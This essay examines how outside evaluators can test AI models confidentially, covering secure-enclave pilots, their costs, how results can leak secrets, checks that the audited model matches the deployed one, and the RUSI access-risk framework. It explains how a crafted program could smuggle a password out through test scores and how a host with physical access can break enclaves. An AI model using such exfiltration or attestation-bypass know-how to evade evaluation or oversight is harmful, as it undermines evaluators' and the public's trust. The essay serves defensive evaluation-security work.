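### Two pilots

In 2024, OpenMined tried an early version with Anthropic and UK AISI, then called the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used public stand-ins for the secrets: GPT-2 for Anthropic's model, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio for the institute's questions.

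The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everybody on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4 per cent. The participants spent the rest preparing and approving the test.

The pilot failed to hide the model's architecture from the researcher who wrote the test. This was harmless with GPT-2 but wouldn't be with an unreleased model. Participants also found the security checks too technical and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser. Because nothing in the pilot was secret, it couldn't show whether a company would trust the system with its real weights.

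In 2026, Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, in a secure enclave with one Nvidia H100 chip so that outside organisations could test it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the trial on 27 August. AVERI, a non-profit AI auditor, used prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore.

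OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and that Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses. The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives reasons to qualify the second claim. AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code, because rebuilding the model's software from open-source parts would have taken too much work. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly, because building it requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

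Google also owned the model and the cloud, so AVERI had to trust it at several points where the design was supposed to make trust unnecessary. The trial still protected prompts better than Google's ordinary service, where careless logging could put them into training data. A leak from the enclave would probably have required deliberate tampering. The technical report omits the model's scores and how long the tests took.

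### What the protection costs

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5 per cent, but they cite a 2023 post by Nvidia, not a measurement from the trial. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports the measured overhead of its own prototype. The team ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B in an Amazon enclave, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, and compared it with the same model outside an enclave. They also ran an uncompressed version on a graphics chip.

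| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct on a broad knowledge test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6 |
| No enclave, graphics chip | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9 |

With the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10 per cent slower than an ordinary processor, but it cost 2.2 times as much because it needed a larger machine. The paper says the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the graphics chip. By the paper's own prices, the ordinary processor cost 21.7 times as much as the chip, and the enclave cost about 48 times as much.

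Most of this difference arises because Amazon's enclaves couldn't use graphics chips. Schnabl and colleagues expect that with chips such as the H100 the overhead could fall to about five times, which is still far more than 5 per cent. The overhead for a leading model is unknown, because both pilots used small models and a leading model needs many chips working together. Tests that retrain the model may have even higher overhead. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns of substantial overhead when training involves a lot of data, because the system has to encrypt everything that goes in and out.

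After the Gemini trial, Trask and colleagues concluded that legal agreements and code review had become the bottleneck, which fits the 27 minutes that preparation and approval took in 2024. Computing may therefore not be the main constraint.

### What can leave with the results

An enclave protects data while a program is running, but a permitted result can still reveal a secret. The amount depends on how many different results are possible. If each result can take m values, then k results can carry at most

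k log₂ m

bits of information. A score between 0 and 500 carries about 9 bits. A random 20-character password contains about 131, so a program written for the purpose could smuggle it out in 15 such scores. A limit on the size of each result therefore works only with a limit on the number of runs.

Limits on how much information can leave a secure environment are much harder to set for interpretability. The activations at a single token might consist of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits, enough to hold a page or two of text. Even one bit can be too much if it reveals personal data, such as whether a patient's record was in the training data.

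Someone could review the results before they leave the secure environment, but it's not obvious who should. A developer that reads the model's answers can guess many of the evaluator's questions, and the evaluator can't be the only check on what it takes out. The two could appoint a neutral reviewer or approve a filtering program in advance. They could also add random noise to the results, though this would make the audit less precise.

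Approval in advance works for a fixed list of questions but not for exploratory interpretability, where each analysis depends on the last. For this kind of repeated checking, Tlaie and Farrell recommend attribution patching, which uses little compute to estimate which parts of a model affect an answer. If a researcher needed 40 analyses and each took 27 minutes to prepare and approve, as in the 2024 pilot, preparation and approval alone would take 18 hours.

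The parties could save time by approving a family of analyses at once, such as all probes that return only their accuracy. PySyft also lets evaluators debug their code on a mock model, but the mock won't contain the unexpected patterns that interpretability researchers look for.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

An attestation can show which file the evaluator tested, but not whether customers use the same file. Trask and colleagues do not describe any check that the Gemini weights in the enclave matched those Google serves to the public.

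Schnabl and colleagues designed their system to provide such a check. After an audit, the enclave publishes a signed record that links the fingerprints of the model and the test to the score. The developer later serves the model from another enclave, which starts only if the fingerprint matches. Each answer a user receives comes with a statement linking it to the audited model, and the user could later show this statement to a regulator.

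Checking every answer need not take much computation. The prototype in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) calculates the fingerprint of the weights once, at startup, and reuses it for every answer.

The weights are only part of a deployed system, though. A different system prompt or a missing filter can change how the same model behaves. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt for anyone to check.

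These checks work only if the developer serves customers from enclaves. They also make updates more work, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint and the audit no longer applies. Schnabl and colleagues let an audit of a compressed model stand in for an audit of the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was made from the full one. But that doesn't prove the two behave alike. In their tests, the compressed model in the enclave answered 51 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly and the uncompressed one 59 per cent, though part of the difference came from other settings.

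### When the hardware fails

All of this depends on the chip's security, and researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a cheap and fairly simple attack that defeated the latest protections from all three main chipmakers. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system.

A remote attacker would struggle to get either, but the company that runs the data centre has both. The attack therefore matters most when the enclave's owner is the party that isn't supposed to see inside, as in the Gemini trial. A neutral host with guarded premises would be safer.

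Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' chips. If there are three makers and each one's protection has a 5 per cent chance of being broken, independently of the others, the chance that all three are broken is about 1 in 8,000, so a result would be very hard to fake. But the secrets are then in three places, and the chance that at least one protection is broken rises from 5 to 14 per cent. The chances also aren't independent, since the 2025 attack worked on all three makers' chips.

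### The RUSI framework

Better chips wouldn't protect against a stolen password or an account someone forgot to close. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) also covers these risks. The report, published in May by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Google supported the project.

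The report sorts the dangers of outside access into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the developer built it
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after the evaluation ends

Its example of accidental exposure is Meta's LLaMA. In 2023, Meta gave the model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

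Hurel and colleagues use a matrix to rate each kind of access against each danger. They rate permission to change a model's weights as the riskiest overall, but even ordinary prompting gets a "high" rating for bypassing safeguards. They describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. They match each danger with technical, procedural and contractual measures. Against theft, they list enclaves, environments that block exports, logs of each session and a duty to destroy data afterwards. They also recommend that accounts expire automatically.

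The report also recommends that developers and evaluators adopt shared terms for access, such as AL1 to AL3, and shared standards for granting, monitoring and ending it, and that they revise these as they learn from incidents. This would spare evaluators from negotiating everything from scratch with each developer. But the framework mainly protects the developer's model, and barely addresses users' conversations or how to keep an evaluator's questions from the developer.

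The first recommendation in RUSI's online summary, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, is "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation". This principle is sensible, since an untested model can also endanger the public. However, the full report deliberately doesn't define sufficient access, and it names nobody to settle the matter when a developer calls a request too risky, so a developer could endorse the principle and still refuse every difficult request.

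### Choosing an environment

| | Supervised room | Remote interface | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for users | Evaluators can't copy records but may read and remember them | Good if only totals come back | Good while the test runs; afterwards it depends on what comes out |
| Protection for the developer | Strong against copying, weaker against what people remember | Strong if somebody limits the results | Strong if the chip holds and somebody limits the results |
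| Protection for the evaluator | Weak: the developer can watch | Weak: the developer can read the questions and alter the results | Strong if the evaluator can check the code and the attestation |
| Main costs | Travel and supervision | Building the interface and reviewing programs | Special hardware, legal agreements and code review |
| Tests that suit it | Exploratory interpretability, investigations of incidents | Planned analyses of activations, fine-tuning | Secret question sets, checks that the tested model is the one in use |

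An evaluator could use both an enclave for its secret questions and a supervised room for investigating surprising answers. Confidential computing isn't yet proven on the largest models, but that doesn't justify refusing outside evaluation. A developer could offer a supervised room now, and the evaluator could bring only questions it doesn't need to keep secret.
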